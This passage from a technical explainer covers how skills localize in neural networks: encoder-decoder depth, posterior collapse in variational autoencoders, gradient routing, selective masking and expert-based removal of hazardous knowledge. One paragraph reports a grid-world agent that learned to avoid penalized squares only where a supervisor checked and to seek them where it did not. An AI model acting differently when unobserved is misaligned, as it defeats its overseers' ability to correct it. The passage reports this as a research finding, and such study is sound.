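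However, the extra encoder layers were small and sat on top of a model that already had 32 large layers, so they could add little, and the result doesn't compare a deep encoder with a deep decoder. In the same paper's ordinary translation models, which have eight decoder layers, increasing the encoder from eight layers to 40 raised BLEU on general translation from 30.1 to 32.1. The simplest reading of both results is that depth helps most in whichever half currently limits the system's performance.

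The large encoder had also learned language long before the decoder existed. When the researchers froze it throughout training, BLEU was 33.7, almost the same as the 33.9 they got by training everything together in the second stage. The encoder therefore already had nearly all of the abilities it contributed, which left little for joint training to divide between the encoder and decoder.

The best split between encoder and decoder differs across studies that train both from scratch on general text. In *Return of the Encoder*, Elfeki, Liu and Voegele (2025) trained language models with 330 million parameters to fill in missing text, using 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them for separate tasks. The table shows scores for word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is the maximum.

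| Encoder and decoder layers | Answering questions about a text | Summarizing | Translating program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 32 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 22 and 22 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 32 and 12 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

All three models had about the same perplexity after pretraining. The deeper encoder helped most in question answering, where the input is long and the answer short. On essay writing, all three scored 0.31. Elfeki and colleagues attribute the advantage to the encoder's harder job of relating all parts of the input to one another. Their results support this explanation for question answering, but not as a general rule.

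Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, found that the decoder should be the deeper half. Their encoder reads the text so far, and their decoder fills in the next block of b tokens, starting from a partly or fully masked block. They tried many splits at fixed total depth, across several model sizes and budgets of training computation. The best share of layers for the decoder depended only on the block size, at about

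0.556 + 0.043 · log₂ b

This share is 64% for blocks of four tokens and 77% for blocks of 32. In a model with 24 layers, the decoder should have about 15 in the first case and 18 or 19 in the second. The trend agrees with what Kasai and colleagues saw in translation, since a decoder that fills in more words at once can rely less on neighboring words that are already finished and needs more layers. Unlike in translation, the text so far and the next block are in the same language, so there is no separate step of decoding a foreign sentence that the encoder could take over.

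Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters but tested only encoders and decoders of equal depth. One of their experiments gives a hint about how much a decoder depends on its encoder. The encoder read the first half of a text, and the decoder continued it. When the researchers gave the encoder just one token, predictions on short texts became clearly worse. This drop in quality was much smaller in larger models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because their decoders are stronger.

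### Why a strong decoder may do better alone

A translation decoder needs its encoder because it has no other access to the meaning of the source sentence. But when the decoder has to produce the same text or image that the encoder receives, it can learn the whole task by itself if it predicts each word or pixel from the previous ones. Researchers have often found this in variational autoencoders, where the decoder stops using the latent code, a failure called posterior collapse.

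In a variational autoencoder, the encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), and draws a code z from it. The decoder assigns x a probability p(x|z). A third distribution, the prior p(z), describes which codes are common before one has seen any input. The loss is the average of

−log p(x|z) + log q(z|x) − log p(z)

The first term is the error in reproducing x. The other two, averaged over codes, measure how much information about x the encoder puts into the code. They are zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every input.

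Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain collapse by treating this loss as the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit x to someone who has the same trained networks:

1. The sender picks a code z and transmits it, which costs −log p(z).
2. The sender transmits whatever is needed to recover x from z, which costs −log p(x|z).
3. The receiver now knows x and can run the encoder too. The sender's choice among the plausible codes can therefore carry a second message, which refunds −log q(z|x).

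The total is the loss. One can rewrite it with Bayes' rule, p(z) · p(x|z) = p(x) · p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, meaning the codes that really are plausible for x according to the decoder and the prior. Substituting gives

loss = −log p(x) + average of [log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

The last part is the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. The average of −log p(x) can't be lower than the entropy of the data, the shortest possible average message. So a model that uses its code needs at least

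entropy of the data + mismatch

Encoders usually output a simple distribution, such as a bell curve for each number in the code, while the true posterior can have any shape, so some mismatch is hard to avoid. But if the decoder ignores the code, the data don't make any code more or less plausible. The true posterior then equals the prior, which the encoder can match exactly.

Suppose the entropy of the data is 100 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the mismatch is 2 nats. A decoder that can model the data perfectly by itself reaches a loss of 100 nats, while a model that uses the code reaches 102 at best, so the code goes unused. If the decoder alone could only reach 105, using the code would save up to 3 nats.

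Putting information in the code does not in itself raise the total loss. Suppose the code holds 30 nats of information about x. This adds 30 nats to the loss, but with a perfect encoder the decoder would then need only 70 more, for the same total of 100 as when it ignores the code. With the mismatch, the decoder needs 72, so using the code raises the total to 102, and ignoring it gives a lower loss.

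This efficiency argument is the same kind that worked for grokking, because the loss includes the resource it refers to. It also predicts partial collapse, in which the code carries only what the decoder can't predict from nearby words or pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The code carried 37.3 bits per image when the decoder predicted each pixel from the code alone, and 19.2 bits when the decoder also had access to a small patch of neighboring pixels. With the patch, reconstructions kept the overall shape of the digit but often changed details such as stroke thickness. The patch was too small for this decoder to model the images as well without a code. On a version of the same dataset, it needed 87.6 nats per image without one, compared with 78.5 for the full model, so the code saved more nats than its mismatch added.

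With color photographs, the code often lost part of the color, which is easy to guess from neighboring pixels. When the researchers gave the decoder only gray versions of those pixels, the code retained more color. This change hardly affected the network's other abilities, so the result is good evidence that what the decoder can predict determines what the encoder passes on. But on a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the reconstruction was sometimes a different character, so limiting the decoder to small patches doesn't guarantee that the code will hold what a person considers important.

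### Collapse as a failure of training

The older explanation is that early in training, the encoder's output carries little information about x, but the loss already penalizes any information in the code. Suppose the code adds 5 nats to the loss at this stage and improves the decoder's predictions by only 1 nat. Erasing that information lowers the loss by 4 nats immediately, even if the code would later have improved predictions by 10. The decoder then learns to predict without the code, and a code that has no effect on the output gets no useful gradient. This resembles the race between two pathways, with the decoder as the faster one.

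The two explanations differ on whether a better solution exists. According to the message-length argument, a powerful enough decoder should ignore the code even with perfect optimization. According to the older account, training gets stuck at a solution worse than one it could have reached. Each can be true of different models, and Chen and colleagues don't deny that training is difficult. They used two of the usual remedies in their own experiments.

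The remedies change the comparison between using and ignoring the code in different ways. The table applies them to the invented example.

| Remedy | Loss if the decoder ignores the code | Loss if it uses the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 102 |
| Weaker decoder | 105 | 102 |
| Annealing, at the start | 100 | 72 |
| Annealing, at the end | 100 | 102 |
| Free bits (3 nats) | 103 | 102 |
| Auxiliary loss, main decoder's error only | 100 | 72 |

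An early remedy was to weaken the decoder. In text models, for example, researchers randomly hid some of the previous words from it. The remedy's success shows that the decoder's strength matters, but it fits both explanations, because a weaker decoder has more to gain from the code and also learns more slowly to do without it.

Annealing starts with little or no penalty on information in the code and gradually raises the penalty to its normal level. It is the most informative remedy because training ends with the ordinary loss. If the model still uses its code long after the penalty has returned to normal, and has a lower loss than the decoder alone, then ordinary training missed a better solution. If the model stops using the code again, as it should in the example, the message-length argument probably holds for that model.

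With free bits, the loss includes a fixed minimum penalty for information even when the code contains less, so erasing the first few nats does not lower the loss. This protects the code early in training, but it also permanently compensates for some of the mismatch, as Chen and colleagues note. Either effect could explain a success.

In *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders*, Lucas and Verbeek (2017) kept the decoder strong and added a second, simple one. The simple decoder has to reconstruct the image, or a coarser version of it, from the code alone, without using neighboring pixels. The encoder must therefore put information about the image into the code, even if the main decoder ignores it. In principle, using that information can improve the main decoder's predictions and can't make them worse.

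Their models generated images with a coherent overall structure while the main decoder supplied the detail. A model can therefore have a powerful decoder and still learn a useful code. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because their argument concerns the ordinary loss, and here an added loss rewards the model for using the code. The result supports their view that whether a model uses the code depends on how much using it raises the loss.

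*Cola2* (2026) describes a language model whose decoder also depends on its code. One network generates a continuous latent code, and the decoder turns it into text. Replacing the code with zeros, a new random sample, or another text's code lowered accuracy, and another text's code lowered it most. Such a code resembles the codes the decoder normally receives but has the wrong content, so the decoder must have been using the content. Zeros lowered accuracy less, probably because training had sometimes omitted the code.

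*Cola2* also compared ways to divide 3 billion parameters between the two networks. Giving 2 billion to the network that generates the code and 1 billion to the decoder resulted in 44.4% accuracy, at least 3.3 points higher than any other division tested. Here too the researchers set the division, and training only determined what each network did with its parameters.

### When one input is easier to learn from

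Some systems have several encoders, for example one for images and one for sound, and a shared output. The encoders all train on the same remaining error, so the one that learns first can slow down the others by reducing that error, as happens with parallel pathways in a linear network. The amount of slowing depends on how much the inputs overlap.

Suppose inputs A and B are two noisy measurements of a quantity t, and the network estimates t as a·A + b·B. Let t have a variance of 1 and let the noise in each measurement have a variance of 0.25. With both weights at zero, the average squared error is 1. The gradient that pulls b upward is proportional to the average of

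(t − a·A − b·B) · B

which is 1 at the start. Now let the network learn to use A first. The best weight for A alone is 0.8, and the error falls to 0.2. The pull on b falls to 0.2 as well, a fifth of what it was. If each encoder has two layers and starts with small weights, B's contribution now takes about five times as long to grow by any given factor.

What happens in the end depends on the noise:

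| Noise in the two measurements | Pull on b once A is learned | Error with A alone | Lowest error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Identical | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the noise is independent, each measurement helps correct the other's errors. The best solution gives each a weight of about 0.44, and gradient descent eventually reaches it however late B began. The network then neglects B only temporarily, although the neglect will look permanent if training stops early. If the noise is identical, B adds nothing to A, and the network may never learn to use it. That does no harm until A is missing or unreliable, when the network could have used B instead. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto's freezing experiments produced the same kind of lasting neglect.

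Accuracy is a poor guide to either problem. In the independent case, learning B first lowers the error by 0.8, but learning it after A lowers the error by only 0.09. An experimenter who adds B to a network that already uses A might conclude that B contains little information, even though it is as informative as A.

A translation decoder uses both the words it has already written and the encoder's output. He et al. measured how much each mattered by randomly removing words during translation, while otherwise supplying the correct earlier words so that one error would not cause others. In ordinary models, performance fell most when words were missing from the decoder's own input, less when they were missing from the source sentence, and least when the gaps were in the encoder's output. Models that predict all words in parallel can't use earlier words in this way. Their performance fell most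 with gaps in the source sentence, less with gaps in the encoder's output, and least with gaps in the decoder's own input. A decoder thus depends less on the source when it can use the earlier words, which are an easier clue. The experiment tested models only after training, so it doesn't show that they learned to use the easier clue first or that doing so slowed down learning from the source.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are likely to have the same problem. They usually combine an image encoder with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Many questions can be partly answered from their wording. A model that has never seen a picture can guess that a banana is yellow, and each correct guess leaves less error for the image encoder to learn from. But a picture of a green banana provides information that the wording doesn't, so the calculation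 predicts that, with enough such examples, the image encoder's learning will be delayed but not prevented.

One could test this by giving the model the image from a different question, as *Cola2* did with codes, and repeating the test throughout training. If wrong images hurt performance little at first and much more later, the image encoder was just slow to learn. If they never hurt it much, one would also have to train the image encoder without the question's wording to find out whether it could have learned the answers at all.

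## Can designers choose where a skill goes?

Shen and colleagues shifted retrieval toward attention by freezing recurrent layers early in training. Sparsity penalties make a network divide its work more sharply, but they don't let designers choose which part learns what. Methods that control which parameters learn from which data do allow that choice. Researchers can also use these methods to test explanations of localization. If a skill moves when only the learning signal changes, something other than how efficiently each part can perform it determined where it went.

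### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to put a skill in a chosen region of a network, so that designers can later remove it:

1. Reserve a region, such as a few neurons in several layers.
2. Label some of the training data that teaches the skill.
3. Run every example through the whole network as usual.
4. On labeled examples, block the gradients outside the region, so that only the region learns. On all other examples, update everything.
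5. After training, delete the region.

Let A be the reserved region in a network with the output A(x) + B(x). The gradient for a parameter b in B is then

α · (A(x) + B(x) − t) · ∂B(x)/∂b

with α = 0 on labeled examples and α = 1 on the rest. The network's output and the loss stay the same. In larger networks, Cloud and colleagues apply such masks only in some layers.

In a first test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. Training also penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder, trained afterward on only the second half of the code, reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Codes learned from one set of digits normally work well for the other set too, so this separation was not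 automatic.

### Why unlabeled data follows

Designers often can't label all the unwanted data, so they can't leave it all out of training. Routing a few labeled examples can still help, because it can localize much more than those examples. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. That number also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

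This effect is called absorption. A proposed explanation is that labeled examples create useful features in the region, and these features then reduce the error on related unlabeled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

The equations for two competing pathways lead to the same prediction. Suppose the region and the rest of the network are two-layer pathways that both start at 0.001, and half of the examples have labels. The region learns from all the examples and the rest of the network from only the unlabeled half, so the region learns twice as fast and ends up with 97% of the skill. With labels on 10% of the examples, the region ends up with only 66%. If designers instead filter out the labeled examples, the rest of the network learns the whole skill from the unlabeled ones, but more slowly.

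Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the skill than filtering did. They also tested DEMix, which sends labeled stories through one expert and all other stories through another. The expert for labeled stories takes no part in predicting unlabeled ones, so it can't reduce the error on them. As expected from the explanation, absorption did not occur, and deleting that expert removed the skill only when every tree story had a label.

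In another experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with two kinds of target square, diamonds and ghosts. The reward could depend on the kind of square only for the few squares that a supervisor checked, and the agent could see which ones those were. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid checked ghosts and seek unchecked ones. Cloud and colleagues used the checked squares to train one expert for each kind of square, then steered the agent with the diamond expert. With 5% of squares checked, it did about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision. The checked squares also trained the gate that chose between the experts, so they had more influence than labels have in the pathway calculation.

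Routing made the model of children's stories worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words and word fragments about virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text, so the region held much more than virology. The damage became specific to virology only after brief fine-tuning on ordinary text. Even after later retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

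### Stricter masks and larger models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter with selective gradient masking. They computed all gradients normally and then discarded those for parameters outside the region, which avoids distorting the gradients that reach earlier layers. They also switched the region off on some of the text they wanted the model to keep learning from, so the rest of the network would learn to work without it.

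The researchers used this method to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage into the rest of the network, measured as the ratio of those two token counts, was therefore below 1%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, and was higher in smaller models.

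To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish text through a trained model with all masks off. Relative to parameter size, the gradients were much larger in the region than elsewhere. But in the rest of the network, gradients from Spanish were almost as strong as those from English, so gradient size alone doesn't explain the low leakage.

In a second test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same loss on general topics. At equal general loss, it was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were also left out. One likely reason is that those models still learned some biology from articles on other subjects.

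The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps with selective masking, the same as with the broad filter, but only 50 after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on unwanted text. The masked model's slightly weaker general ability may account for some of its resistance to relearning.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own small module alongside the main network. Labels determine which module is active, and in their main language experiment half of the batches from a subject also update the main network. They measure performance as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. In models with 800 million parameters, the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics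 and the Lisp programming language worked about as well as filtering. Low-rank adapters, which are small additions trained on top of a finished model, did equally well.

The difference appeared when half of the data had no label. After removal, performance on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Even successful removal normally leaves a score well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps on every subject. Roland and colleagues attribute the modules' lower score to absorption but have not tested that directly. With complete labels, masking gradients during pretraining was not necessary to keep a subject out of the main parameters, because the model could learn it later in an adapter. However, several modules could be active at once without interfering much, while combined adapters generally performed worse. The module method's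 results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

These methods control where a model first learns something. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move knowledge that is already spread through a mixture of experts. Their method, REX, copies the eight experts in each layer that activate more often on hazardous text than on general text, adds the copies to the layer, and scales down the originals. Hazardous text then trains only the new experts, while general text trains only the old ones, with the new ones disabled. Added losses push the router toward the same division. Finally, the researchers delete the new experts and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

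In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts after cleanup lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, from 80.8% to 32.4%. Guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU fell by 2.9 points.

Results for another model, Intern-S2, show how much of the knowledge had really moved.

| New experts | Old parameters | WMDP-Bio score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Before cleanup | 79.4 |
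| Removed | Before cleanup | 64.3 |
| Present | After cleanup | 61.9 |
| Removed | After cleanup | 29.6 |

Removing only the new experts lowers the score by 15 points, cleaning only the old parameters lowers it by 17.5, and doing both lowers it by 50. One would expect this pattern when two parts of a network can each supply much of the same skill. REX therefore put the knowledge in the new experts without fully removing it from the old parameters. The new experts mattered more than random ones, since removing the same number of random old experts left the score at 78.9%.

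Jin and colleagues also tested whether the separation lasts. They put the new experts back, trained the whole model without masks on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and removed the experts again. WMDP-Bio scores rose from 32.4% to 42.8% in Qwen3.5, from 33.6% to 41.3% in Gemma 4, and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2. After RMU alone, the score in Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX held up better, but the new experts were present during retraining and could absorb what the model relearned, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method resists someone who receives only the reduced model and retrains it.

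### One pool of experts for each document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) get experts to specialize by topic without topic labels. They assume that most documents stay on one topic, so they restrict all tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. The router averages each expert's softmax weight over the document and puts the experts with the highest averages in the pool. It then selects each token's experts from that pool.

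Suppose there are four experts, each token picks one, and the pool holds two.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2, so token 3 goes to expert 2, although the router would otherwise have picked expert 3. Expert 2 then trains on this document's topic, and the usual feedback loop can make it a better choice for similar documents. During training, the pool size varies randomly from document to document so that the model doesn't depend on one size. Load balancing has to cover many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues' results would suggest.

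Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts, each with 128 experts per layer and 14 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. With all experts available, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the ordinary mixture scored 42.4%, but EMO was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests. The researchers then kept only the experts most active on a given subject.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the ordinary mixture |
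|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

Full MMLU scores are only about 17 points above guessing, so a 15-point loss erases most of the ordinary mixture's advantage over guessing. EMO's experts for a subject are therefore nearly sufficient for it. They may not be necessary, because the other experts could hold copies of the same skills. Testing this would require removing a subject's experts and measuring how well the remaining ones perform on it.

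The pools also changed what the experts specialized in. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by routing, the groups in the ordinary mixture were mostly kinds of word, such as prepositions, while those in EMO were topics, such as health or US politics. The two models had the same architecture, so experts don't have to specialize in kinds of word. The division depends on which tokens can share experts during training.

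### Separating domains by label

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-Based Language Models*, use labels to push domains toward different experts. For each domain in a batch, they average the router's softmax weights over all its text. They then compare every pair of domains and add the average of

−log(divergence between the two domains' averages)

to the loss. The divergence is 0 if both domains use the experts in the same proportions and about 0.69 if they share none. Load balancing rewards varied routing in general, and the new term rewards variation between domains.

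At 15 billion parameters, an ordinary mixture averaged 35.6 on seven tests. Three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics) raised the average to 36.3, and 49 finer labels raised it to 36.7. At 3 billion parameters, three labels gave slightly worse results than none. The scores are low and the differences small, though every version with the added term reached a lower prediction loss at that size.

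To test specialization, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's rows in one layer at a time, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. In most layers, this did more damage to the models trained with the added term, so their experts were less interchangeable. The shuffling doesn't show that each expert handled a domain, but maps of expert use also became more distinct between domains in some layers.

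### Shielding a language model from a robot's gradients

Designers can also block gradients between components, regardless of the training data. Many robot controllers combine a pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, with a new component called the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal states into movements. The action expert starts with random weights, and its gradients can disrupt what the backbone learned in pretraining.

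*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) blocks these gradients. The action expert still reads the backbone's attention keys and values, but gradient descent treats them as constants. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting actions written as tokens. Freezing the backbone instead gave performance as low as 0%, because its existing knowledge was not enough to control a robot.

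When a robot had to put particular objects in a drawer, the model followed instructions worse without the block. But it followed them well without the block when it also trained on general images and text. On another task, an earlier model with no block needed 7.5 times as many training steps. That model also never learned to predict action tokens, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the block. On a standard set of tabletop tasks, the new method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and the earlier model scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

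Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *FineART*. They trained four otherwise similar models, varying whether the block was present and whether training included naming the next step of a task. The table shows the average success rate on six tasks.

| | With the block (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at naming the next step | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| No such practice | 26.0 | 17.3 |

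Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the difference in the second is more convincing. The effect also varied by task. Among the models that practiced naming steps, the one without the block did better at folding towels, succeeding 44% of the time compared with 32%. These success rates suggest that the block can preserve useful knowledge, but we can't tell from them where the robot's new skills are.

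### How much designers must know in advance

The methods differ in what they require and in how well researchers have tested the result.

| Method | Needed in advance | Evidence that the skill stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, separate modules | Labels for much of the relevant text | Relearning is about as hard as after filtering |
| REX | A collection of the relevant text | Later training partly restores the skill elsewhere |
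| EMO | Where each document begins and ends | Keeping the right experts preserves the skill |
| Expert Divergence Learning | A domain label for each text | Shuffling the experts does more damage |
| Gradient block in robots | Which component to protect | Only indirect, from better performance in some tests |

Methods that need less information give designers less control. EMO makes a document's tokens share experts, but it doesn't determine which topics form or which experts get them. Expert Divergence Learning lets designers specify the domains but leaves the choice of experts to chance. Only masking lets designers choose the exact neurons in advance.

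Masking also provides the clearest evidence about causes. In the bilingual model, the region for Spanish was one attention head out of 32 and a few ordinary neurons in each layer. Nothing suggests that Spanish needed less weight norm there, yet it settled in that region because the other parameters had fewer chances to learn it. So access to the learning signal can determine where a skill goes when several regions could perform it. This doesn't rule out an effect of weight norm. Testing for one would require routing a skill to a region where it needs more norm, removing the masks, and continuing training with weight decay to see whether the skill moves.

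### Skills that share parts

A designer can reserve a region for a subject, but the subject may depend on skills that many other subjects need. In Gemma 4, removing REX's experts for cybersecurity lowered the scores on hazardous cybersecurity questions and school mathematics by 9.5 points each. After further training, the same removal lowered the cybersecurity score by 11.1 points and the mathematics score by only 2.2, so some of the overlap was avoidable.

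Closely related subjects are harder to separate. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57 to 75% of the total loss on MMLU came from the biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of its questions. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking handled a similar problem better than filtering. The masked model knew less biology than a model trained without those articles, but kept more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment.

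Cloud and colleagues argue that routing may allow better compromises of this kind, but that when a skill is removed, harm to others that depend on it can be unavoidable. Roland and colleagues likewise warn that when skills overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. The remaining skills can also make up for some of what was removed. If someone pastes the removed facts into a prompt, a model that can still read and reason may be able to use them, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.
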